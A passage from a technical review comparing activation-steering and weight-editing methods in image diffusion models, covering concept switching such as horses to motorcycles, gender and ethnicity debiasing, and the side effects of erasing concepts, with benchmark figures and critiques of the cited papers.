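The similarity continues beyond the strength of one full switch. At twice that strength, the FID for cows was 77.3 with MidSteer and 85.7 with LEACE-Switch, and at two and a half times it was 162.3 and 166.2. By then, prompts for a cow were producing motorcycles. With MidSteer, those pictures scored 55.1 for "cow" and 62.6 for "motorcycle". Plain reflection did so earliest, at one and a half times its normal strength, with scores of 52.4 for "cow" and 66.2 for "motorcycle". In the example, tripling the strength moves the cow to (−0.6, 0.9, 0.9),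 with as much motorcycle as cow.

An editor who already knows which activations contain horses can use a simpler method, ordinary steering by addition, on those activations alone. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) studied edits to language models that change only the activations with the source concept. They proved that the smallest such edit that makes the average of these activations equal the target group's average is to add the difference between the two averages. This method would leave motorcycles and cows unchanged only as reliably as the editor could identify the horses. MidSteer doesn't need to identify them because it multiplies every activation by the same matrix.

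Singh and colleagues also explain why erasing a concept is a poor substitute for switching it. Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text in a language model doesn't steer it toward harmless text, and might even increase its toxic output. Similarly, removing the difference between violence and peace from an image generator doesn't make its pictures peaceful.

Preparing MidSteer takes a moderate amount of computation. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate S from 50,000 prompts, which took less than 15 minutes for SANA, and each set of 1,000 concept prompts then takes about a minute. In a test on a language model, using more than 5,000 prompts to estimate S changed the results little, so 50,000 may be more than necessary.

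### Half a horse

The pictures changed abruptly from horses to motorcycles, which have no natural halfway point between them. With plain reflection at strength 1, which removes the difference between the two concepts, horse prompts still scored 70.0 for "horse" and 50.8 for "motorcycle". At strength 1.5, the scores were 53.4 and 68.3. In the example, these strengths take the horse to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0), so most of the switch took place within a quarter of the distance between horse and motorcycle.

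At strength 1, LEACE-Switch gave intermediate scores of 65.0 and 56.5. These are averages over 800 pictures, so they could equally come from a mixture of horses and motorcycles or from 800 hybrids. MidSteer's scale runs from 0 for no edit to 1 for a full switch, but Gaintseva and colleagues report its image results only from 1 upwards, so whether it could produce anything between a horse and a motorcycle remains untested.

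### Chihuahuas, muffins and Mickey Mouse

MidSteer had its clearest advantage when replacing chihuahuas with muffins in Stable Diffusion XL. At the normal strengths, the score for "chihuahua" was 43.7 with plain reflection and 44.3 with MidSteer, so both methods removed the dogs about equally well. The FID for other dogs was 79.7 with plain reflection and 35.1 with MidSteer. MidSteer's FID was also lower for cats (22.7 versus 41.7), wolves (16.9 versus 30.4) and legislators (23.9 versus 26.7). Prompts for a muffin still produced muffins with MidSteer but not with plain reflection.

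Replacing Snoopy with Mickey gave mixed results. MidSteer needed a strength of 1.5 to match plain reflection, with Snoopy scores of 56.0 and 57.0. At these strengths, it changed Mickey and ordinary dogs much less but the other three subjects more:

| FID when Snoopy becomes Mickey | Plain reflection, strength 2 | MidSteer, strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 72.3 | 34.8 |
| Dog | 40.6 | 25.9 |
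| Pikachu | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Spongebob | 33.5 | 42.7 |
| Legislator | 21.1 | 29.1 |

The theorem behind MidSteer allows for this. MidSteer minimises the average change over all activations, so it can still change a particular subject more than another method does.

MidSteer also scored much better than plain reflection on motorcycles in SANA, with an FID of 8.7 compared with 229.0. But some of the SANA figures look wrong. When LEACE-Switch replaced horses, the FID for pigs was 12.6 at strength 2, 220.6 at strength 3 and 20.4 at strength 4. Steadily strengthening an edit shouldn't ruin the images of pigs and then restore them, so the figure for strength 3 probably comes from a faulty run.

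### Violence to peace

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to replace violence with peace, an abstract pair of concepts without a fixed shape. Their summary for Stable Diffusion XL gives these results, with all three methods at the same strengths:

| Method and strength | Violence (lower is better) | Peace (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
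| Plain, 3 | 42.2 | 74.5 | 93.6 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 88.9 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 12.5 | 90.5 | 101.5 |
| Plain, 5 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

MidSteer removed the most violence. The paper's text also says that MidSteer had the highest peace score, and that plain steering either removed less violence or distorted the pictures more, as shown by a higher FID. But plain steering had the higher peace score at strength 5 and the lower FID at both strengths.

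Comparing the methods at equal strengths is unfair, however, because a strength of 5 is five full switches for MidSteer and two and a half for the other methods. MidSteer at strength 3 left less violence than plain steering at strength 5 (12.5 against 20.8) and changed the pictures less (101.5 against 122.2), though its peace score was lower.

The detailed results allow a more closely matched comparison, because at twice the strength of a full switch, plain steering and MidSteer had nearly the same effect on violence prompts. The table gives CLIP scores for the pictures generated from those prompts and the FID for five other subjects.

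| | Plain, 4 | LEACE-Switch, 4 | MidSteer, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence prompts: score for "violence" | 51.5 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Violence prompts: score for "peace" | 59.9 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| FID, peace | 120.5 | 155.5 | 63.9 |
| FID, calm | 57.9 | 80.1 | 41.9 |
| FID, nature | 48.2 | 66.6 | 33.2 |
| FID, sadness | 87.3 | 65.4 | 56.6 |
| FID, anger | 123.4 | 82.2 | 83.2 |

In this comparison, MidSteer changed every other subject less than plain steering did, but it still changed pictures of peace considerably. Their score for "peace" rose from 54.9 to 59.1, so they moved further towards the target, as did the motorcycle that contained a little horse.

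Anger changed most. At MidSteer's strength of 5, pictures of anger scored 57.8 for "peace", up from 48.8 without the edit. Anger and violence probably overlap in the model, as they do in photographs, so replacing violence also replaces some of the anger. On SANA, at twice the strength of a full switch, MidSteer again changed calm and nature less than plain steering did, but this overlap made it change anger more (95.7 against 69.2) and sadness more (79.7 against 71.6).

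### When concept arithmetic is exact

Adding a fixed vector can replace horses with motorcycles cleanly only if the switch requires the same change whatever else is in the picture. *Concept Algebra* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) shows when this holds for a diffusion model's noise predictions. Apart from a scaling factor, a noise prediction is the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image x given the prompt, which is the direction in which x would become more probable.

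Their condition, causal separability, requires that the information in a picture can be divided into parts so that each concept influences only its own part and the parts are independent of each other once the concepts are fixed. One part could be the outlines and another the colours, so the parts need not be regions of the picture.

Let z be the object and w the setting. If they are separable, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. The gradient is then a sum of two terms, one for each concept:

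$$\nabla \log p(x \mid z, w) = a(x, z) + b(x, w)$$

Changing the horse to a motorcycle adds a(x, motorcycle) − a(x, horse). This difference doesn't depend on the setting, so the same edit is exact in both a meadow and a car park.

Real pictures probably seldom meet this condition exactly. A rider holds reins on a horse and handlebars on a motorcycle, so the position of the hands depends on both the rider and the mount. An object's shadow depends on its shape and the light, and a polished fuel tank reflects the setting. Object and painting style are more nearly separable, because many objects keep much the same outline across many styles, although a loose style changes the outline.

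The prompts also matter. Horses and meadows can be separable if the model can draw each without the other, even if they usually appear together in the training photographs. But if an editor compares "a horse" with "a motorcycle", the model may draw a meadow for the first and a road for the second. The setting term b then doesn't cancel, and the difference includes the change from meadow to road, much as White's smile vector included gender.

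Even perfect separability would not justify using the same concept vector for every picture and denoising step, because the difference a(x, motorcycle) − a(x, horse) depends on the noisy image x and can vary across both. The separability result also concerns the network's final prediction, whereas a steering edit is made at an earlier layer, and every later layer can combine the edit with the rest of the picture.

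## Changing the gender and ethnicity of generated people

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated a man in only 7 of 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a photo of a nurse", and a woman in only 7 of 1,000 for "a photo of a technician". Neither prompt mentions gender, so an engineer who wants a more even mix can steer some pictures towards men and others towards women, and can do the same with ethnicity. It is difficult to change gender or ethnicity without also changing the person's job, the clothes or the room.

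### EquiSteer

In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) add demographic vectors to cross-attention outputs, the same activations that CASteer edits to remove Snoopy. They build the gender vectors from 126 pairs of prompts such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". For each ethnicity (the paper's term is "race", and its categories are White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino), they use 210 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one names the ethnicity. None of these prompts mentions a profession.

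When the model generates a picture, the method works as follows for gender:

1. At the first denoising step, take the dot product of each patch with each gender vector in one chosen layer, and keep the largest value for each vector. If either value exceeds its threshold, assume that the prompt already names a gender and leave the picture alone.
2. Otherwise, pick a gender at random, with equal chances.
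3. In every cross-attention layer and at every step, use projection removal to delete whatever the activation already contains along the gender vectors.
4. Add the vector for the chosen gender. The strength is the average of the largest dot products in pictures whose prompts name that gender.

The threshold lies halfway between the average for prompts that name the gender and the average for prompts that don't. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts for a male professional produced men about 99% of the time with this threshold check and about 73% without it.

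Step 4 adds the same amount to every patch, even though the strength comes from the patch where gender is most visible. Suppose the vector for "woman" is (1, 0) and the strength is 4. A patch of a man's face at (−3, 4) becomes (4, 4), and a patch of the wall behind him at (0, 6) becomes (4, 6). A landscape would also receive a gender vector, because its low dot products would cause it to be treated as a neutral prompt.

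Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight professions, with 1,000 pictures each, on four models. They measured the average gap, over the professions, between the share of one gender and 50%. The table gives the results for three of the models. CMMD is similar to FID but uses CLIP's features, and lower values are better.

| Model | Gender gap | CLIP score | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 → 0.051 | 26.42 → 26.63 | 0.532 → 0.519 |
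| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.381 → 0.075 | 26.51 → 26.75 | 0.794 → 0.796 |
| SANA | 0.473 → 0.097 | 26.93 → 26.77 | 0.890 → 0.905 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering raised the share of women among generated doctors from 8.1% to 50.0%, and the share of men among generated nurses from 0.7% to 43.2%. Technicians were harder to balance, with 37.5% women after steering.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because other tables in the paper give larger gaps for the same default settings. The gap after steering was 0.253 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.120 on SDXL in a test of different thresholds, and 0.239 on SDXL in a comparison of classifiers. Those tests used 100 pictures per profession, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.04 if the split were even. Two people also labelled a small sample from SANA, pooled over all the professions, and saw women in 36% of 50 unsteered pictures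 and 24% of 50 steered ones. Pooling hides the original bias, since female nurses offset male CEOs, but a method that generated men and women equally often would very rarely produce as few as 24% women.

The quality scores hardly changed, but they come from 30,000 ordinary captions and don't measure how each picture differs from its unsteered version. The paper gives no numbers on whether steering gender alone also changed ethnicity, age, clothing, pose or setting.

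The closest evidence on whether steering one attribute affects another comes from steering several together. On SANA, steering gender and ethnicity reduced the ethnicity gap (the average distance of the five ethnic groups' shares from 20%) from 0.237 to 0.074. When Gaintseva and colleagues also steered age and body type, the gap was 0.111. They conclude that adding attributes makes none of the others materially worse, but the ethnicity gap on SANA grew by half. On SDXL, it hardly changed (0.049 and 0.047).

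### Who judges the person's ethnicity?

A generated person has no gender or ethnicity beyond what viewers see in the picture, so the best a classifier can do is match people's judgments. Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP for most of their measurements. They compared GPT-4o's labels with those of the two human annotators, then checked CLIP against GPT-4o.

For gender, CLIP and GPT-4o agreed on at least 98% of pictures. For ethnicity, they agreed on only 59.5% for SDXL and 45.7% for SANA. Of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP gave the same label to 26% on SDXL and 5% on SANA, and often labelled the rest Latino or Asian. CLIP therefore understated the share of White people in the original pictures. Steering reduced the ethnicity gap on SDXL by 35% when measured with CLIP's labels and by 65% when measured with GPT-4o's.

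GPT-4o is a better judge, but relying on it can still bias the results. The two annotators agreed on only about 80% of ethnicity labels, and the comparison left out roughly a fifth of the pictures because GPT-4o's labels for them were uncertain. People who don't fit one of the five categories are probably overrepresented in the excluded pictures, so a method could look balanced partly because it produces faces that are easy to classify. The human labels do confirm a large change, with the share of White people falling from 68% to 16% on SDXL.

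### Balancing a whole batch

In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) generated about 100 pictures together and adjusted the gender mix of the whole batch, rather than assigning a gender to each picture. At each step, a linear classifier estimated every picture's gender from its h-space activations, taken from the U-Net's bottleneck. The method then adjusted those activations to bring the batch's mix closer to a chosen target.

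This tends to change the faces already near the boundary between the classifier's two categories. Parihar and colleagues had found that forcing a clearly female face to become male often distorted it, while borderline faces changed easily. However, the method can't balance pictures that users request one at a time.

For "a photo of a doctor" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender imbalance score fell from 0.355 (about 75% one gender) to 0.015, and FID fell from 70.11 to 67.36. For firefighters, the imbalance fell from 0.235 to 0.093. On a model of celebrity faces, the gender imbalance fell from 0.178 to 0.049, and the ethnicity imbalance, measured with only two categories, fell from 0.334 to 0.113.

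FID here compares the generated pictures with real photographs that have a balanced mix of the attribute, so better balance can lower it even if the pictures are no more realistic. A simpler h-space edit had an even lower gender imbalance (0.001) and a much lower FID (37.40 against 50.27), although its pictures contained visible artefacts. The main results do not measure whether changing gender also changed ethnicity, clothing or pose.

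### Features that carry the bias

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the parts of the bottleneck activation that determine gender, age and ethnicity. They trained a sparse autoencoder, then measured how much each learned feature contributed to a small classifier's estimates of these attributes. Their method, DiffLens, strengthens or weakens only the features that contribute most. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) is another attempt to control gender bias with such features.

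On Stable Diffusion, DiffLens reduced the average gender imbalance across four occupations from 0.564 to 0.046 and the average age imbalance from 0.752 to 0.049. It reduced the ethnicity imbalance less, from 0.558 to 0.401, whereas the h-space vectors that Li, Shen and colleagues trained in 2023 lowered it to 0.175. DiffLens kept the images more similar to the originals (0.91 against 0.82 on a CLIP measure), but this must be partly because it changed fewer people's ethnicity.

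The features suggest how leakage could happen. Those that contributed to gender included short hair and a moustache. A feature for faces seen from the side contributed to both gender and age, because side views often showed older men. Weakening it to make a person female might therefore also turn the head and make the person younger. Shi and colleagues identified these features by looking at pictures and did not measure how often a gender edit changed pose or age. They show examples in which smiles and glasses remain after the edit, but their similarity score covers the whole picture, so it doesn't show which attribute changed.

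### The house behind the successful man

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, directly measured changes to the surroundings. With the prompt "face of successful man with his house", earlier methods made the men more ethnically varied but introduced another stereotype by showing some groups in front of poorer or more run-down houses.

Their alternative adds the words of a second prompt, such as "a female person", to the cross-attention layers. A small network predicts how strongly each patch should attend to the new words, so the edit varies by patch, unlike one made with a fixed vector. The network is trained with outlines of people, from which it learns to change the person and leave the rest of the image alone. It also trains on examples that already show a woman, from which it learns to do nothing when the attribute is present.

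Park and colleagues tested the method with prompts that placed people from 36 occupations in suitable settings, such as a nurse in a hospital. They removed the person from each edited picture and compared the rest with the unedited picture generated from the same noise. Imbalance is 0 when the groups are evenly split and 1 when everyone belongs to one group.

| Method | Gender imbalance | LPIPS outside the person | Ethnicity imbalance | LPIPS outside the person |
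|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.71 | – | 0.55 | – |
| UCE, a weight edit | 0.49 | 0.220 | 0.41 | 0.189 |
| Li and Shen's h-space vectors | 0.31 | 0.321 | 0.23 | 0.334 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.042 |

The h-space vectors balanced the pictures better than UCE but changed the surroundings more. They also changed pictures without people. On 14,926 captions of such scenes, the FID relative to the unedited model's pictures was 15.8 with the gender vectors and 21.7 with the ethnicity vectors, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the new method. Park and colleagues attribute the damage to adding fixed vectors without regard to position. EquiSteer also adds its vector everywhere, though at a different point in the network, so it would be worth testing the same way.

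They measured changes to clothes and equipment by comparing whole pictures with DINO, an image network whose features capture details such as a stethoscope. Similarity after gender edits was 0.94 with their method and 0.62 with the h-space vectors. Like LPIPS, this score also reflects the requested change. They did not report whether gender edits changed ethnicity or whether ethnicity edits changed gender. Their ethnicity figures also depend on CLIP.

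Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, tested how attributes affect each other, although they changed the prompt instead of steering. They balanced eight attributes one at a time for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that another attribute became less balanced in 29.4% of cases. That figure counts every decline, however small, in sets of about 48 pictures. Chance alone would make many scores fall slightly, so the true rate of leakage could be much lower.

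In some examples, diversifying one attribute made another less varied. In one model, asking for athletes of different ethnicities reduced the balance of genders, because most of the South Asian athletes were men. In FLUX, balancing the gender of musicians made their ages less varied.

### Is a missing beard leakage?

Suppose an editor turns a bearded man into a woman and the beard disappears. One standard for judging the result is that only what was named should change. Taken literally, this means the woman should have a beard, since the editor asked only for a change of gender. Another standard is that the edit should also change whatever would typically differ in a picture of a woman. Few such pictures show beards, so the beard should go.

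The literal reading is also a problem because a picture conveys gender only through features such as face shape, hair and clothes, so an edit that preserved all of them would change nothing. Anyone who applies the first standard must therefore decide which features belong to gender before counting changes to the others as leakage. That decision is easy for a beard but not for hair length or clothing.

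The two standards conflict over details such as ties. Suppose 80% of a model's male doctors wear a tie, but only 10% of the doctors it draws for "a female doctor" do. An edit that turns 100 of the men into women and keeps all 80 ties passes the first standard but fails the second, because far too many of the women wear ties. If the edit also removes 70 of the ties, it matches the typical share but fails the first standard, because it changes something the editor didn't name in 70 pictures.

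| Requested change | What else happens | Change only what was named | Change what is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | The beard goes | Fails if read literally | Passes |
| Male doctor to female doctor | The tie stays | Passes | Fails if most female doctors have none |
| Male doctor to female doctor | The stethoscope goes | Fails | Fails if most female doctors have one |
| White man to Black man | The house becomes run-down | Fails | Passes if the reference pictures contain that stereotype |

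The last row shows the danger of the second standard. "Typical" might refer to the model's own pictures, its training photographs or the real population, and the first two can contain the stereotypes that the editor wants to remove. The choice of goal can change an edit's score from positive to negative. Shukla and colleagues scored an edit that varied the clothes of computer programmers at +0.88 when the goal was an even mix of formal and informal dress. The same edit scored −0.79 when the goal was the mix in 48 photographs from Google Images, where most programmers dressed informally.

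The two standards also need different tests. An engineer can check the first by comparing two pictures made from the same noise, as Park and colleagues did for the area outside the person. Checking the second takes a set of pictures, because a single female doctor with a tie is not a mistake. Similarly, ageing one person shouldn't necessarily add glasses, but a large group of older people would normally include more people with glasses than a younger group.

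For balancing images of doctors, it seems sensible to mix the two standards by holding the job and setting fixed while letting the person's hair and beard follow what is typical. EquiSteer's vectors are closer to the second standard, because they contain whatever regularly distinguishes the men the model generates from the women. But those men and women are on beaches or playing guitar, so the vector for "woman" may pull a doctor towards a typical woman instead of a typical female doctor. Gaintseva and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the steered doctors with the 300 they had already generated from prompts that named the doctor's gender.

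## What removing an object does to the rest of the picture

The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) tests six weight edits on Stable Diffusion, not activation steering. It is the main case here because it measures side effects in more detail than steering studies usually do. For example, SEE covers 79 objects in many variants, while the CASteer test checked five other subjects after removing Snoopy.

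*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) sorts the objects into 11 groups, such as vehicles, furniture and food. A prompt can give an object one of three sizes or no size, and the same goes for colours and materials. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in all. With four pictures per prompt, each diffusion model produces 20,224 pictures. CLIP classifies them, and three vision-language models answer questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". In the main results, the averages from CLIP and the three vision-language models are within three percentage points of each other.

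### Damage to the objects that should survive

If an editor removes "cup", the model should no longer draw any cups, including red cups and small wooden cups, but should still draw the other 78 objects in all their variants. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested object in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Weight edit | Objects that should survive | Objects that should disappear |
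|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| UCE | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| RECE | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| MACE | 55.5% | 28.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| ESD | 53.9% | 32.8% |
| SPM | 53.3% | 34.4% |

Removal was often incomplete. SPM removed the least and also did the most damage, so a weaker removal did not guarantee better preservation.

Saha and colleagues found that removing an object did the most damage to objects close to it, whether they measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors or by the number of adjectives that differed. With four of the edits, removing "cup" reduced the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the wine glasses that should have been there from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In another example, models from which "blue couch" had been removed could no longer draw a blue chair.

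In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran a control test and found much less damage from some of the same edits. They removed 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Ten were objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. After each removal, they generated ten pictures of each of the other 12 concepts.

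| Method | How it removes the concept | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Calculates new cross-attention weights | 75.0% |
| RECE | Repeats a similar calculation | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | Retrains the cross-attention weights | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Retrains the U-Net more broadly | 70.4% |
| Task vector | Trains the model on the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way | 60.4% |
| STEREO | Retrains for especially thorough removal | 52.8% |
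| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to get worse at the concept | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with other concepts. In the pictures, removing Van Gogh with either method also spoiled churches and Picassos. The task-vector method is the most similar to steering, since it subtracts the difference between two sets of weights, multiplied by a strength of 1.75.

Lu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model in this test, but in another of their tests a classifier recognised 78.0% of the unedited model's pictures of these concepts. If that is a fair baseline, UCE lowered the score by about 3 percentage points, compared with 25 in SEE.

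The adjectives may explain some of this gap. SEE sometimes removes an object named with an adjective, such as "green broccoli", and after that edit none of the models shown could draw a green handbag. Weakening "green" can damage many objects at once, and 63 of the 64 prompts for each object contain an adjective. The averages combine these removals with those of plain objects, so SEE's figures probably overstate the damage from removing a plain "couch".

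*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested neighbouring and unrelated concepts separately after removing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods. Recognition rates are scaled so that the unedited model scores 100. UCE kept 88.6 for neighbours and 99.3 for unrelated concepts, ESD kept 80.6 and 97.0, and STEREO kept 18.0 and 70.8. On FLUX, a newer model, ESD left neighbours at 36 to 41 and unrelated concepts at 95 to 99.

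Whether some of these neighbours should stay is debatable. Those of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. Someone who removes dogs presumably wants labradors removed too, and under SEE's rules they should be. The neighbours of "castle" are other buildings, such as palaces, which should stay. STEREO scored 32.0 for preserving the neighbours of "castle" and only 1.8 for those of "dog", but much of that difference may reflect successful removal of dogs.

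Removing a concept can also change the people in unrelated pictures. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five removal methods on a benchmark of 206 concepts. It compared pictures for neutral prompts such as "a person" with pictures for prompts that named a gender or ethnicity. The edits made the neutral pictures more male and more white, to varying degrees. Most of the methods also damaged concepts that looked similar to the removed one more than they damaged randomly chosen concepts.

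### The blue couch and the potted plant

Saha and colleagues use "attribute leakage" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that an adjective intended for the removed object ends up describing another object. For example, if an editor removes "couch" and then asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant may turn blue.

Even without any edit, CLIP found the adjective on the wrong object in 35.0% of pictures. After the edits, the figure ranged from 52.1% for UCE to 61.1% for SPM. Saha and colleagues describe the increase as 17.13% to 26.08%, but these are percentage points. Relative to the unedited model, leakage rose by about half to three quarters. The three vision-language models gave similar results, as did Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

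The increase probably doesn't come from CLIP matching adjectives to the wrong objects, although this can happen. For example, CLIP might score a picture of a blue couch beside a green plant as if it showed a blue plant. But most of the blue couches were in the unedited model's pictures, so these errors should have raised that model's score more than the others'.

| Kind of adjective | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM |
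|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3% | 66.5% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Colour | 20.4% | 50.1% | 45.5% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Material | 30.2% | 39.8% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 60.3% |

Size ended with the highest rates, and Saha and colleagues conclude that it leaks most, but it also started with the highest rates. The rate for colour rose by 25 to 30 points, more than size for every edit and more than material for every edit except SPM. Size is also hard to judge from a picture. A donut looks small beside a couch, but if the couch disappears and the donut fills the frame, a judge may well call it large. In the example of "a large couch and a donut", CLIP's rate for "large donut" rose from 32% to between 74% and 83%.

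Saha and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention maps, which show how strongly each patch of the picture draws on a given word. Before they removed "bench", the map for "wooden" was concentrated on the bench. Afterward it was concentrated on a bird, and the picture showed a wooden bird. This makes sense because the edit removes the bench but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, where it can still influence whatever else the model draws. However, the evidence is a few examples, and the map could have moved because the bird was already turning wooden. Forcing the edited model to use the old map would test this. If the bird then had feathers again, the shift in attention was probably the cause.

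The maps for the removed objects reversed the usual pattern. In an unedited model, attention to an object's name is concentrated when the object appears and diffuse when it doesn't. After the edits, attention to "horse" or "couch" was diffuse when the object still appeared and concentrated when it had gone. Edits with more diffuse attention tended to be less successful at removing the object.

### Would steering do less damage?

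Nobody appears to have run activation steering on SEE. Storing a projection in the weights is a weight edit, so SEE could test it like any other. Clipped or conditional steering can't be stored this way, so its side effects may differ.

*RASteer* provides the closest direct comparison, testing the clipped version of CASteer and several weight edits under the same conditions. This table shows the results of removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID measured against the unedited model's pictures of Mickey.

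| Method | Snoopy recognised | Mickey recognised | FID, Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.9% | 99.6% | 93 |
| SPM | 77.5% | 98.8% | 36 |
| MACE | 62.9% | 89.2% | 130 |
| RECE | 46.2% | 99.6% | 92 |
| CASteer, clipped | 35.0% | 94.6% | 180 |
| ESD-u | 32.1% | 83.3% | 233 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 99.6% | 82 |

Whether activation steering or weight editing changes the rest of a picture less depends on the test. CASteer removed more of Snoopy than most of the weight edits did, but it also changed Mickey more than all of them except ESD-u. When the methods were set to remove unsafe content and then given ordinary captions, CASteer changed the pictures less, with an average LPIPS of 0.351, compared with 0.380 for RECE and 0.618 for UCE.

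Clipping gives other concepts limited protection. It spares activations whose dot product with the vector is negative, but 65% of the activations from concepts that should have stayed were positive, so they were edited. Of the target's activations, 21% were not positive and escaped the edit. In one example, removing Sonic the Hedgehog turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. RASteer did better by removing the part of the vector shared with other concepts. However, Mickey was on its list of concepts to protect, so his low FID is weak evidence of how well it preserves unlisted characters.

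Results for SAeUron, which steers with sparse autoencoder features, vary widely between studies. In the *RASteer* comparison, it left Snoopy recognisable in 72.5% of pictures and Mickey in 98.8%. Wang and colleagues found that its average score for preserving neighbours was only 59.0, although this covers four animals and leaves out the castle, for which SAeUron had no features. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), it removed every target, but the CLIP score used to check the model's general ability fell from 25.75 to 14.07. SAeUron's multiplier has to be tuned for each object, so different settings could explain much of the variation.

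Wang and colleagues also argue that some damage is unavoidable for any method. Let L be the most that the chance of a horse appearing can fall for each unit by which an edit moves the activation. To lower that chance from 1 to ε, the edit must move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. If other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse's region of activation space, the edit moves them too, and the average movement of the other concepts is at least

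$$\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

With L = 0.1, lowering the chance to 0.05 takes a movement of at least 9.5 units. If κ = 0.8, the other concepts move by at least 7.6 units on average.

The argument's weak point is the step from a shared region to an average over all other concepts. Suppose donkeys share 80% of the horse's region but are only one of 100 other concepts. Moving every donkey by 9.5 units then moves the average by 0.095. The bound is more plausible for neighbouring concepts alone.

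The proof also assumes that the edit moves every activation in the horse's region, even one produced by a prompt for a donkey. A weight edit could avoid this by treating the words "horse" and "donkey" differently. Plain steering can't, because it calculates the change from the activation alone, so identical activations receive the same change. The argument therefore applies more directly to steering than to weight edits. There is still some room for a cleaner edit, because Wang and colleagues average the activations over all patches at one layer, and two pictures with the same average can differ in individual patches.

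Evidence from language models suggests that comparing the vector for "couch" with the vectors for other objects may not predict the damage well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others, and found that the similarity between their vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects. Many effects were also asymmetric, so that strengthening one behaviour amplified another, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. Glasses and age also affected each other unequally in face generators.

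Removing several concepts at once can erase other parts of the picture. *ActErase* (2026), which redirects activations during generation, reports that when there were many concepts to remove, its method erased the human figure instead of the concepts.

Conditional steering should help more with similar objects than with attribute leakage. If an editor has removed cups and someone asks for a wine glass, a classifier like SHIFT's or DSAS's could recognise that there is no cup and leave the picture nearly unchanged. But if the editor is removing couches, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant triggers the edit at full strength. Suppose a patch has 3 units of "couch" and 2 of "blue". Projection removal turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), removing "couch" but keeping "blue". Later layers and denoising steps may then draw something else blue there or spread the colour to the plant.

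Running SEE's two-object prompts with CASteer would show how often this happens. *Mosaic* (2026) has a related benchmark that lists, for each prompt, the other visual elements that should remain after the removal. Checking images against such a list would reveal a missing plant, but a check for "potted plant" alone would miss a change in the plant's color to blue.
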